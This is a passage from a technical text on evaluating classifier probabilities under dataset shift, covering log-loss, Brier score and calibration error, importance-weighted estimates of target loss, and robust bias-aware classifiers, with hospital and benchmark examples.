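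To compare a classifier with a baseline or another classifier, one should subtract the two losses case by case and compute the interval for the average difference. This largely cancels the variation from cases that are hard for both. Here the classifier's loss is 0.129 bits worse than that of a constant forecast of the class frequencies, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.22, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 250 cases in the same proportions, the interval would include zero. The interval for the classifier's accuracy, 89.4% to 93.0%, includes the constant forecast's 90% even with all 1,000 cases.

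### Results by group

The OLVG readmission model shows why each group needs its own baseline. At Amsterdam UMC, its average prediction was 8.5% for cardiac surgery patients, against an outcome rate of 2.2%. The overall figures imply an average prediction of about 11.3% for the other patients, against a rate of 9.2%. If the model had given every patient its average prediction for their group, its log-loss would have been 0.204 bits for cardiac surgery patients and 0.447 for the others. The loss would be lower for cardiac surgery patients only because the outcome is rarer among them. Compared with predicting each group's own outcome rate, the model would lose an extra 0.051 bits per cardiac surgery patient and 0.003 bits per other patient.

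Small groups give unstable results. A sample of 50 cardiac surgery patients would contain about one patient with the outcome on average, and a third of such samples would contain none.

Breaking results down by true class is also useful. Xia, Han and Mascolo (2022), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift*, added noise to sound recordings that classifiers used to detect COVID-19. As they increased one kind of noise, four of the five methods classed more recordings as negative. Accuracy fell because half of the test recordings were positive. If most had been negative, as in ordinary screening, the same change could have raised accuracy while the classifiers missed more infections.

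### Extreme losses

If a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.000001, the loss is 19.9 bits, as much as the total for 131 cases where it gives the true label 0.9. One such case in a sample of 200 adds 0.1 bits to the average. If one in 200 target cases has a loss this large, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimated log-loss is then about 0.1 bits too low. The bootstrap can't correct this because it only reuses losses already in the sample, so its interval will also be too narrow.

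Log-loss is infinite when a classifier gives a true label zero probability. Sometimes the zero is only a rounding error, for example when someone has saved predictions to three decimal places. Computing the loss directly from the network's raw scores, before software converts them to probabilities, avoids most such errors. If zeros remain, evaluators usually clip the probabilities, raising any below a chosen floor to that floor.

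The floor used to clip probabilities can change the average log-loss a lot. If five of 1,000 true labels have a probability of zero, they add 0.05 bits to the average with a floor of 0.001, 0.10 bits with a floor of 10⁻⁶ and 0.20 bits with a floor of 10⁻¹². Clipping also hides how extreme the errors were, so a report should state the floor and how many true labels fell below it. A high floor distorts predictions over many classes. With 1,000 classes and a floor of 0.001, the clipped probabilities can add up to almost 2. Mixing a small share of the uniform prediction into every prediction removes the zeros and keeps the sum at 1. The evaluator should then compute entropy from the same adjusted predictions, because otherwise the log-loss and entropy would describe different forecasts.

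The floor can also affect calibration error. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, lowering the floor from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² changed one system's expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling by up to 3.1 percentage points on shifted class mixtures. This is probably because temperature scaling works on log probabilities, and the two floors are far apart on a log scale.

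The median loss does not reflect any of the errors of a classifier that is right more than half the time, though some evaluators might prefer it because a few extreme cases hardly affect it. In the example, the median is 0.014 bits for the overconfident classifier and 0.152 bits for the class frequencies, so it ranks the two in the wrong order. It is best reported with the average loss and the share of the total loss that comes from the worst 1% of cases.

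### The Brier score

The Brier score is also proper but has an upper limit. For one case it is

Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0 to 2. With two classes, a true label with a probability of 0.01 costs 1.96 and one with a probability of 0.000001 costs 2.00, while the log-loss rises from 6.6 to 19.9 bits. A few extreme errors therefore can't dominate the average, and the evaluator needs no floor.

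The Brier score and log-loss can rank forecasts differently. In the example, the Brier score is 0.173 for the classifier and 0.180 for the class frequencies, so the classifier does better. Log-loss favours the class frequencies because it penalises confident errors much more. When the two scores rank forecasts differently, the evaluator should look at those errors and consider how much harm they would do in practice.

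The Brier score works poorly for rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster predicts 0.01%, the expected Brier score is only about 1% higher than for the correct forecast, while the expected log-loss is 65% higher.

Published Brier scores don't all use the same formula. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the one above. Ovadia and colleagues print a version that divides by the number of classes, so it cannot exceed 0.2 for ten classes. Their ten-class tables contain values up to 0.747, so they must use the undivided version. Xia and colleagues give (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the true label, and ignore the other probabilities. For two classes this is half the usual score, but for three or more it is no longer proper.

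### Tests with increasing shift

For their 2019 comparison, Ovadia and colleagues corrupted the test images of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities each. For models that predict clicks on online advertisements in the Criteo dataset, they replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values. They tested ordinary networks and several methods meant to improve predicted probabilities, including an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

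The table shows quartiles over the corrupted versions of each dataset, with log-loss converted from natural logarithms to bits. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the lower and upper quartiles of log-loss for CIFAR-10.)

| Dataset and method | Log-loss, lower quartile | Log-loss, median | Log-loss, upper quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.83 | 1.62 | 3.40 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
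| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.68 | 1.26 | 2.43 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.23 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 2.68 | 4.20 | 6.21 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.34 | 3.53 | 5.28 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Criteo, ordinary | 0.84 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Criteo, ensemble | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On both image datasets, accuracy fell and calibration error rose as the corruption became stronger. Low calibration error on ordinary test images did not usually carry over to corrupted ones.

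Giving all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability yields a log-loss of 3.32 bits, and the ordinary network did worse than this on about a quarter of the corrupted versions. About 25% of the Criteo examples are clicks, and always predicting a 25% chance of a click gives a log-loss of about 0.81 bits. The ordinary network did worse than this baseline on at least three quarters of the corrupted versions, and the ensemble's median was only slightly better than the baseline. ECE doesn't show the ensemble's advantage on Criteo, since it is about the same for both methods.

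Another Criteo model, which used a Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference, had a log-loss of 10.8 bits but a Brier score of only 0.512, close to the 0.5 of a uniform prediction. These values fit a model that always gives a click a probability near zero. Such a model is wrong about a quarter of the time, and its log-loss on each error would be about 42 bits.

The paper presents entropy only in plots. Ideally, entropy rises as accuracy falls. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference gave higher entropy and better Brier scores than the other methods, although it was the least accurate on the original digits.

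Xia and colleagues found that predictive entropy often fails to rise enough when inputs are distorted. They tested five methods on COVID-19 sounds, breathing sounds and heart recordings, applying several kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. In the COVID-19 task, one kind of distortion lowered the average entropy of most methods at every level, while Brier scores and ECE rose. In the breathing task, entropy usually rose, but too little to keep the classifiers calibrated, and ECE rose as well. In one heart recording, added noise led a Bayesian classifier to mistake an abnormal rhythm for a normal one, and its entropy fell from about 1.57 to 1.41 bits.

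### Tests of newer models

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that shift lowers calibration error in some models. They compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet images with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. As corruption increased, the older models became more overconfident, as in 2019. The newer ones were underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Corruption reduced both the accuracy and the ECE of the newer models, because it raised their confidence relative to their accuracy and so partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models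 and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

More of these predictions were wrong, so the falling ECE did not mean they were better. The loss-entropy gap of such a model probably starts out negative and moves towards zero. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on images of skin lesions, the pattern disappeared, and calibration error again rose together with classification error under 15 kinds of corruption. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar images.

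Results on satellite and aerial images were closer to those of 2019. Lehmann and colleagues took 16 pretrained networks, trained a simple classifier on the output of each and tested them on four datasets with simulated clouds, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third of five cloud severities and 0.15 at the fifth. ECE averaged below 0.04 on clean images but was between 0.32 and 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, and almost every model became overconfident. Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images were about as accurate and well calibrated on clean images as those pretrained on general photographs, but at the third cloud severity their average ECE was higher, at 0.400 compared with 0.241.

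Calibration on clean images was a poor guide to which network would be best calibrated under shift. Lehmann and colleagues compared the networks' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between clean images and the third level of cloud severity, τ was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE. Between the third and fifth levels, it was 0.72 for ECE, so the rankings under cloud were not just noise. Labels from a moderately shifted target may therefore be a better guide to a severely shifted one than clean source data are.

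The same study shows that log-loss and ECE can disagree under shift. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images still lowered log-loss under the heaviest cloud, but it raised ECE from the fourth severity level onwards. ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class, while log-loss depends on the probability of the true class. When most predictions are wrong, these are usually different classes.

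Recent tests of language models mostly measure whether a model's confidence in its answer matches how often the answer is right. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that a new training method lowered the ECE of a 30-billion-parameter model from 0.090 to 0.025 on one set of unfamiliar questions, but only from 0.119 to 0.111 on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested confidence estimates on mathematics problems in languages not used for calibration. The models' raw token probabilities had an ECE of 0.14 and a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.08 and 0.14 for the proposed method. One variant with low ECE on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics changed.

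Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which increases calibration error if the model starts out overconfident but can reduce it if the model starts out underconfident. The evaluator has to check the effect on the target. ECE alone is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and it leaves out much of what log-loss measures. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) uses proper scores, ECE and predictive entropy together, which is a better basis for judging a classifier than any one of them.

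### Averaging over plausible class frequencies

A labelled sample describes the target at the time of sampling, but a hospital may also want to know how a classifier would perform if the disease became more or less common. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith et al., 2025) proposes a form of log-loss for this purpose. It starts from Mark Schervish's result that a proper score is an average of the losses from many yes-or-no decisions. For ordinary log-loss, one can read this as an average over every possible disease frequency, including those too low or too high to matter in a clinic.

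The method averages net benefit only over a plausible range of disease frequencies. Clinicians supply the lower and upper bounds, and the evaluator fixes the relative harm of false alarms and missed cases. At each frequency in the range, Bayes' rule adjusts the predicted probabilities, and the relative harm determines the threshold for acting on them. Net benefit then counts the correct decisions in units of one correctly detected case. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of the frequency, so in a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, frequencies below 1 in 1,000 get about half the weight.

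Flores and colleagues prove that this average equals a rescaled log score with clipped probabilities, so there is no need to simulate the different frequencies. When false alarms and missed cases are equally bad, a patient whose predicted probability would be 0.97 at a disease frequency of 50% gets a positive decision whenever the actual frequency is above 3%. If the plausible range is 1% to 20%, a probability of 0.99 is enough for a positive decision throughout the range. A probability of 0.999999 leads to the same decisions, so the penalty for a false alarm is the same. The clipping limits thus follow from the decisions the hospital expects to make, whereas a floor such as 10⁻⁶ is arbitrary. Bootstrap intervals are also easy to compute because the score is a sum over individual cases.

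The method averages over disease frequencies but keeps the ratio of error costs fixed. Averaging over uncertain costs as well gives formulas that Flores and colleagues consider too opaque and slow to use in practice, and they leave this problem to future work. A hospital that is unsure about its costs can repeat the calculation for several ratios.

The researchers illustrate the approach with predictions of death in hospital from eICU, a database of intensive care patients. The predictions had a higher AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. However, they were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients, a difference that AUC does not measure. The new score expresses ranking and calibration in the same units, so an evaluator can see which matters more. Only about 10% of the patients were African American and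 about 10% of all patients died, so the researchers do not generalise from the result.

The calculation assumes label shift, which probably doesn't hold between OLVG and Amsterdam UMC, because the OLVG model had a lower AUC at Amsterdam UMC. An average computed from OLVG's data over a range of plausible frequencies would therefore have been too optimistic about Amsterdam UMC, even if the range had included the correct frequency of 5.9%.

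## Estimating target log-loss from source labels

Amsterdam UMC could have estimated the OLVG model's log-loss on its own patients before knowing their outcomes, by averaging the model's losses on OLVG's patients and giving more weight to those who resemble Amsterdam UMC's patients. This works if patients with the same measurements have the same risk at both hospitals.

### The weighted estimate

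Let ℓ(x, y) = −log₂ p(y | x) be the loss on one case and w(x) = t(x)/s(x) its importance weight. Under covariate shift, t(x, y) = t(x) s(y | x) = w(x) s(x, y). Multiplying by the loss and summing over all inputs and labels gives

Eₜ[ℓ(x, y)] = Eₛ[w(x) ℓ(x, y)]

The left side is the target log-loss. The right side is an average over the source, which n labelled source cases can estimate:

L̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

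These should be cases that were not used to train the classifier. The same argument with a loss of 1 for every case shows that the weights average 1 on the source.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied these weights to training. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the model with the lowest target loss in the chosen family, even if no model in the family is correct. If the family contains the true label probabilities, ordinary training also finds them, so the weights are unnecessary.

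The weights are necessary for evaluation even when the model is perfect. Suppose the more likely class has a true probability of 0.99 for half of the source inputs (the easy ones) and 0.6 for the other half (the hard ones). A classifier that predicts exactly these probabilities has a source log-loss of 0.526 bits. If 90% of the target inputs are hard, its target log-loss is 0.882 bits. Weighting the source losses by 0.2 for easy inputs and 1.8 for hard ones before averaging gives this target value.

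### When the estimate is valid

The derivation assumes that label probabilities given the input are the same on source and target. The Dutch data show how weighting can fail when they differ. A simplified OLVG model could give every cardiac surgery patient a risk of 8.5% and everyone else 11.3%, which are the real model's average predictions for those groups at Amsterdam UMC. Its log-loss on OLVG's patients would be 0.363 bits. Weighting those patients by group (0.78 for cardiac surgery, 1.33 for the others) raises the estimate for Amsterdam UMC to 0.391 bits, but the true figure there would be 0.332. Weighting made the estimate worse because the outcome was rarer in both groups at Amsterdam UMC (2.2% and 9.2%) than at OLVG (4.3% and 10.8%). Weights based on more detailed measurements would help only if those measurements explained the lower rates.

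People can also break the assumption by reacting to the classifier. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant who learns that debt lowers a model's score more than savings raise it, and so uses $20,000 of savings to pay down debt. If this makes the applicant as likely to repay as others with the same finances, only the inputs have shifted. If paying down the debt improves the score but not the chance of repayment, the old labels are wrong for the new inputs.

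The source must also contain every kind of input that the target contains, because the weighted average leaves out any input for which s(x) is zero. An estimate from Maasstad Ziekenhuis's records would leave out the 47% of Amsterdam UMC's patients who had cardiac surgery.

Under label shift, *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) replaces the weight with t(y)/s(y). In the pneumonia example, each August patient with pneumonia would have a weight of 50 and each patient without it a weight of 0.951. The evaluator then needs the target's class frequencies instead of its inputs.

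### Estimating the weights

Evaluators rarely know the two densities, but they can train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Let d(x) be its probability that an input comes from the target, and let it learn from nₛ source and nₜ target inputs. By Bayes' rule, d(x)/(1 − d(x)) equals nₜ t(x) divided by nₛ s(x), so

w(x) = (nₛ/nₜ) × d(x)/(1 − d(x))

This step needs no labels, but the probabilities must be accurate, especially near 1. With equal sample sizes, a d(x) of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99. A flexible classifier that memorises which sample each input came from will push the weights of the source cases towards zero, so it is better to compute weights for cases it was not trained on.

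Liu and Ziebart list several other methods, including kernel mean matching and kernel density estimation, which estimates the two densities separately. None of them avoids the difficulty of estimating the weight function, which is itself a probability density relative to the source. Estimating it is therefore as hard as estimating a density, as *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) points out, and density estimation is hard when inputs have many dimensions.

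### Weighted cross-validation

Someone who is still building the classifier can use the weights to choose between settings. Ordinary cross-validation splits the source data into parts and measures the loss on each part after training on the others. Sugiyama and colleagues multiply each left-out loss by its importance weight. They prove that when each part is one of the n source cases, the result is an unbiased estimate of the target loss after training on n − 1 cases. The proof holds for any loss, including log-loss, and any training method, but it assumes the weights are known.

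Sugiyama and colleagues used weighted cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training data in a simulated classification task. The average target error was 10.8%, compared with 13.2% for ordinary cross-validation and 9.0% for the best possible choices. They also tested the method on 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, with weights estimated from the data. The task was to recognise which of two movements a person intended, and the signals had changed between the training and test sessions. The weighted method had a lower error than unweighted training in five sets and a higher error in one. It did better than ordinary cross-validation in three sets and never did worse. These gains are small, and Sugiyama and colleagues caution that an unbiased estimate can still vary too much to pick the right model.

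### How a few cases can dominate

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 source cases have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 50.5. The mean weight is 1. The ten heavy cases have 505 of the total weight of 1,000, so 1% of the labels carry about half of the weight in the estimate.

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

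The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (990 × 0.5² + 10 × 50.5²) = 1,000,000 / 25,750, or about 39. If a classifier always gives probability 0.9 to its predicted class and is right 90% of the time on every kind of input, the standard error of its estimated log-loss is 0.15 bits, compared with 0.03 bits for 1,000 equally weighted cases. One more wrong prediction raises the estimate by 0.16 bits if it is among the 10 cases with weight 50.5, but by only 0.0016 bits if it is among the 990 with weight 0.5.

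In large samples, n_eff is about n divided by the second moment of the weights, Eₛ[w²]. For normally distributed inputs there is a formula for the second moment. With equal means, source variance σₛ² and target variance σₜ², it is

Eₛ[w²] = σₛ² / (σₜ √(2σₛ² − σₜ²))

The second moment is finite only if the target variance is less than twice the source variance. Otherwise, t(x)²/s(x) does not shrink in the tails and the integral diverges. With equal variances and means that differ by δ standard deviations, the second moment is exp(δ²). The table applies these formulas to a source with mean 0 and variance 1.

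| Target | Second moment of the weights | Effective size of 1,000 source cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.05, variance 1 | 1.003 | 998 |
| Mean 1, variance 1 | 2.72 | 368 |
| Mean 2, variance 1 | 54.6 | 18 |
| Mean 0, variance 1.5 | 1.15 | 866 |
| Mean 0, variance 1.9 | 2.29 | 436 |
| Mean 0, variance 1.5 in each of 20 independent inputs | 17.8 | 56 |
| Mean 0, variance 2 or more | infinite | no stable value |

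The weights have no upper limit even in the first row, where the two distributions are almost identical, but the huge weights occur only where both distributions have very little mass. The row with 20 inputs is more worrying. Second moments multiply across independent inputs, so a shift that hardly matters for one measurement can make weighting useless for an image or a long patient record.

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) considers a source with a standard deviation of 1 in the middle of a target with a standard deviation of 10. About 76% of the target lies more than three source standard deviations from the mean, where the source has only 0.27% of its cases. Those few source cases therefore get far larger weights than the rest. In the paper's experiments, weighted training worked fairly quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 of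 the target's, just above the 0.71 needed for the weights to have a finite second moment. At a ratio of 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a bound for a fixed classifier whose loss lies between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, then with probability 1 − δ the target loss is above the weighted estimate by at most

2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 Eₛ[w²] ln(1/δ)/n)

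For the 1,000 cases above and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.49, compared with 0.08 if all weights were 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.49 guarantees almost nothing. The problem is worse for log-loss, which has no upper limit. If a classifier never gives any class a probability below 0.01, its loss is at most 6.64 bits, and the margin becomes 3.3 bits.

Without such a floor, a bound needs a condition on the weighted losses. *Relative deviation learning bounds and generalization with unbounded loss functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2019) gives bounds for unbounded losses with a finite moment. For importance weighting, the relevant second moment is that of w(x) ℓ(x, y). It can be large even when the second moment of the weights alone is small, because heavily weighted examples come from regions where the classifier had few training examples and is more likely to be confidently wrong.

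Many people cap the weights at some maximum. In the example, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 39 to 284. It also cuts the heavy cases' share of the total weight from 50.5% to 17%, so the estimate no longer describes the target. Suppose the classifier has a log-loss of 0.469 bits on light cases and 1.42 on heavy ones. Its target log-loss is 0.949 bits, but the capped weights, rescaled to average 1, give 0.629. When Cortes and colleagues capped weights in training, nothing changed until they capped the largest 1%, and then performance got worse. They expect capping to help mainly when large weights come from estimation error. (Liu and Ziebart's classifier avoids reweighting the loss altogether.)

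### Control variates

The number of heavy cases in a sample varies by chance. In the example, a sample of 1,000 has ten on average, but about one sample in 15 has five or fewer. With five, the mean weight is 0.75 instead of 1. If the light and heavy cases in that sample have their expected losses of 0.469 and 1.42 bits, the weighted estimate is 0.592 bits, below the true 0.949. Dividing by the mean weight, a common correction, raises the estimate to 0.789.

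A control variate corrects more of the error. This is a quantity that varies along with the estimate and whose true mean is known, and here it is the weight itself. The corrected estimate is

L̂ + η(w̄ − 1), with η = −Cov(wℓ, w)/Var(w)

where w̄ is the mean weight in the sample. In the example η is −1.43, and the correction adds 0.357 bits, which gives exactly 0.949. It is exact here only because there are just two different weights. In general, the best choice of η leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between wℓ and w.

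The control variate cannot make up for having so few heavy labels. There are only five, so the standard error of their average loss is 0.69 bits, which contributes about 0.35 bits to the standard error of the whole estimate.

Deep embedded validation, a method for choosing between neural networks without target labels, combines this correction with a different way of computing the weights. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes the density ratio from the network's internal features instead of the raw inputs. Networks built for a new target often learn features that look similar on source and target, so the weights vary less. But the label probabilities given those features now have to be the same on source and target. If a network maps two kinds of patients to the same features, and the riskier kind is more common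 on the target, the estimate will be too low even if the risk of each kind is unchanged.

The method has had mixed results. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) notes that its scores can become very large when the weights vary little, because their variance is in the denominator of η. The paper compared several label-free scores on a million saved versions of networks, from ten training algorithms and 31 pairs of source and target. A variant of the method with rescaled weights did better than the original on two of the datasets, but plain source accuracy had the best average performance for six of the ten algorithms. The test measured how well each score ranked networks by target accuracy, which doesn't show how close the score is to the true log-loss.

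### Estimating log-loss without any labels

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, estimate target log-loss from unlabelled target inputs alone. They assume that each input splits into three parts, called views, which are independent of each other given the true label. They do not need covariate shift or any overlap with the source.

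One can then work out how accurate each view's classifier is from how often the classifiers agree. Suppose two classes are equally common and three classifiers, one for each view, make independent errors at the same rate on both classes. Let aᵥ be the accuracy of classifier v and bᵥ = 2aᵥ − 1. If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on a share g of inputs, then 2g − 1 = b₁b₂. With three pairs, one can solve for each accuracy, since b₁² = (b₁b₂)(b₁b₃)/(b₂b₃). For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% for the pairs 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3 give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So b₁ is 0.8, and the three classifiers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, respectively.

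Steinhardt and Liang extend this idea from votes to scores. Their classifier computes a score fᵥ(xᵥ, k) from each view for each class k, adds up the three scores and converts the totals to probabilities. Its log-loss, in nats, is

A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y)

where A(x) is the logarithm of the sum, over classes, of the exponentiated totals. A(x) does not depend on the label, so its average is easy to compute. The unknown part is the average score of the true class. To find it, one needs the class frequencies and the average scores that each view produces for inputs of each class.

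The views are independent given the label, so within a class, the average product of scores from different views equals the product of their averages. The average over all inputs is the sum of these products weighted by class frequency. Steinhardt and Liang measure the averages of single scores and of products of two and three scores, then solve the resulting equations by tensor decomposition, which splits such a sum into its components. With only two views, the equations have no unique solution.

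The solution does not determine which component corresponds to which class. In the voting example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. Steinhardt and Liang choose the assignment with the lowest loss, which is correct if the classifier's scores favour the true class on average. The number of unlabelled inputs needed does not depend on how many measurements each input has, but it grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes. More inputs are also needed when a class is rare or two classes produce similar scores.

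They tested the method on handwritten digits. To guarantee three independent views, they built each image from three different images of the same digit, each supplying a third of the pixels. They trained on 10,000 of these images, then progressively dimmed the test images according to distance from the centre and estimated the loss from 10,000 unlabelled test images. The estimates were accurate across the range of dimming. For comparison, they computed the loss on undimmed images, which would be correct if nothing had changed, and predictive entropy, which would be correct if the classifier were calibrated on the target. The experiment confirms that the equations work when the independence assumption holds, but it doesn't show how often that assumption holds in real data.

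Independence given the outcome is most credible when the views have separate causes of error, such as unrelated sensors observing the same object. It is doubtful for a patient's blood tests, vital signs and clinical notes, because among patients who will be readmitted, the sickest are likely to look worse on all three. Shared errors make the estimate too optimistic. If three classifiers are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, they agree on every input, and the voting formula would estimate their accuracy at 100%.

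One extension requires independence only within subclasses of each label, such as different ways of writing the digit 4. This extension would help with the hospital data if a few levels of severity explained the dependence, but the scores would also have to distinguish those levels. Another extension covers sequences in which past, present and future observations are independent given the current hidden state. Most networks combine all their inputs from the start, so their log-loss doesn't split into three views.

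### Checking a weighted estimate

The mean weight should be close to 1. A high effective sample size is not enough, because it can occur even when the most important cases are missing. With only 100 source cases in the example above, there is a 37% chance that none has a weight of 50.5. All weights are then 0.5 and the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, although half of the target is missing from the data. The mean weight of 0.5 shows the problem, unless someone has rescaled the weights to average 1.

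It helps to list the largest weights and the share of the total held by the top 1%, and to inspect the cases with the largest weights by hand, because a single wrong label among them can noticeably change the estimate. The evaluator should also look for target inputs that the domain classifier separates almost perfectly from the source. If there are many, it is better to estimate log-loss only on the rest of the target and report the share left out.

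Predictive entropy is another check on the weights. Because it depends only on the input, its weighted average on the source should match its plain average on the target. A clear mismatch means the weights are wrong or the sample is too small, but a match doesn't show that the label probabilities are unchanged.

Only target labels can test that assumption. A random sample of 100 target labels would give a standard error of about 0.10 bits in the first example with an effective sample size of 39, compared with 0.15 for the 1,000 weighted source labels. The target sample would give the better estimate, but the two estimates would have to differ by about 0.35 bits to clearly rule out chance. Detecting smaller errors takes more labels. For the simplified OLVG model, Amsterdam UMC would need outcomes for about 600 patients to detect that the weighted estimate of 0.391 bits was too high.

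## Classifiers whose entropy bounds their log-loss

Importance weighting reweights a fixed classifier's losses, so a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the estimate. In 2014, Liu and Ziebart instead proposed a robust bias-aware classifier, which is less certain wherever the source has little data relative to the target. If covariate shift holds and the classifier is built from correct source averages and density ratios, its average predictive entropy on the target is at least as large as its log-loss there. An evaluator could then compute an upper bound on the log-loss from unlabelled target inputs.

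### A game on the target log-loss

A limited number of source labels can determine some averages, such as the share of source cases in class 1, but not the label probabilities at every input. Let f(x, y) be the list of quantities to average, called features, and let c be their averages on the source. Many label distributions q(y | x) match these averages, and Ξ is the set of all of them.

Liu and Ziebart define their classifier as the solution of a game. One player picks predictions p to make the target log-loss small, and an adversary then picks label probabilities q from Ξ to make it large:

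min over p, max over q in Ξ, of Eₜ[−Σₖ q(k | x) log₂ p(k | x)]

The loss is averaged over target inputs, but the limits on the adversary come from the source. The solution is the member of Ξ with the highest average entropy on the target, so the classifier is as uncertain about the target as the source averages allow.

To find this solution, one attaches a multiplier to each source average and sets the derivative with respect to every p(y | x) to zero. The entropy at x counts in proportion to t(x) and the source averages in proportion to s(x), so the ratio of the two densities appears in the result:

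p(y | x) = exp(r(x) θ·f(x, y)) / Σₖ exp(r(x) θ·f(x, k)), with r(x) = s(x)/t(x)

Here θ is the list of multipliers, and r(x) is the inverse of the importance weight. Without r(x), the formula is ordinary logistic regression. A large r(x) pushes the prediction towards certainty. Where the source has no inputs, r(x) is zero and each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K.

Training does not need target labels. The gradient of the target log-loss is the difference between the averages that the classifier's predictions produce on the source inputs and the measured averages c. Training adjusts θ until the two sets of averages match. No source case gets a large weight in this comparison.

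In a small example, type A inputs make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and the rest are type B, so r is 4 for type A and 0.25 for type B. The only feature is the share of class 1, which is 80% on the source. The robust classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.868 for type A and 0.529 for type B, and its target entropy is 0.911 bits. Logistic regression with the same feature predicts 0.8 for every input, and its target entropy is 0.722 bits. The table gives both classifiers' target log-loss under three possible true label distributions, all of which match the source average of 80%.

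| True share of class 1 (type A, type B) | Robust classifier (bits) | Logistic regression (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80% | 0.911 | 0.722 |
| 90%, 40% | 0.911 | 1.322 |
| 100%, 0% | 0.911 | 1.922 |

The robust classifier's log-loss is 0.189 bits higher than logistic regression's if the source pattern holds for both types, but the robust classifier avoids a loss of up to 1.922 bits if the pattern doesn't hold for both.

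### Proof of the bound

Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart (2015) proved in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* that the target entropy of this classifier is at least its target log-loss if the true label distribution belongs to Ξ. Let V be the value of the game, which is the log-loss when both players play optimally.

1. The players can move in either order without changing V, because the loss is convex in p and linear in q, and both players choose from convex sets. So V is also the result when the adversary picks q first.
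2. Once q is known, the best prediction is p = q, and its log-loss is the entropy of q. The adversary therefore picks the member of Ξ with the highest target entropy. This is the robust classifier, so V is the classifier's own target entropy.
3. V is also the highest log-loss that the classifier can have under any label distribution in Ξ. The true distribution is in Ξ, so the true log-loss is at most V.

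The bound holds for the average over the whole target but can fail for a single group. If the true shares in the example are 90% and 40%, the log-loss for type B is 1.019 bits, slightly more than its entropy of 0.998.

In the example, the log-loss is always exactly equal to the entropy. This happens whenever the classifier matches the true source averages exactly and the target includes every kind of source input. The loss on one case, in nats, is ln Z(x) − r(x) θ·f(x, y), where Z(x) is the denominator in the formula. Since r(x) t(x) = s(x), the target average of r(x) f(x, y) is the source average of f(x, y), which is c. The target log-loss is therefore

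L = Eₜ[ln Z(x)] − θ·c

for every label distribution that fits the averages. The classifier's own predictions also fit them, and the log-loss under those is its entropy.

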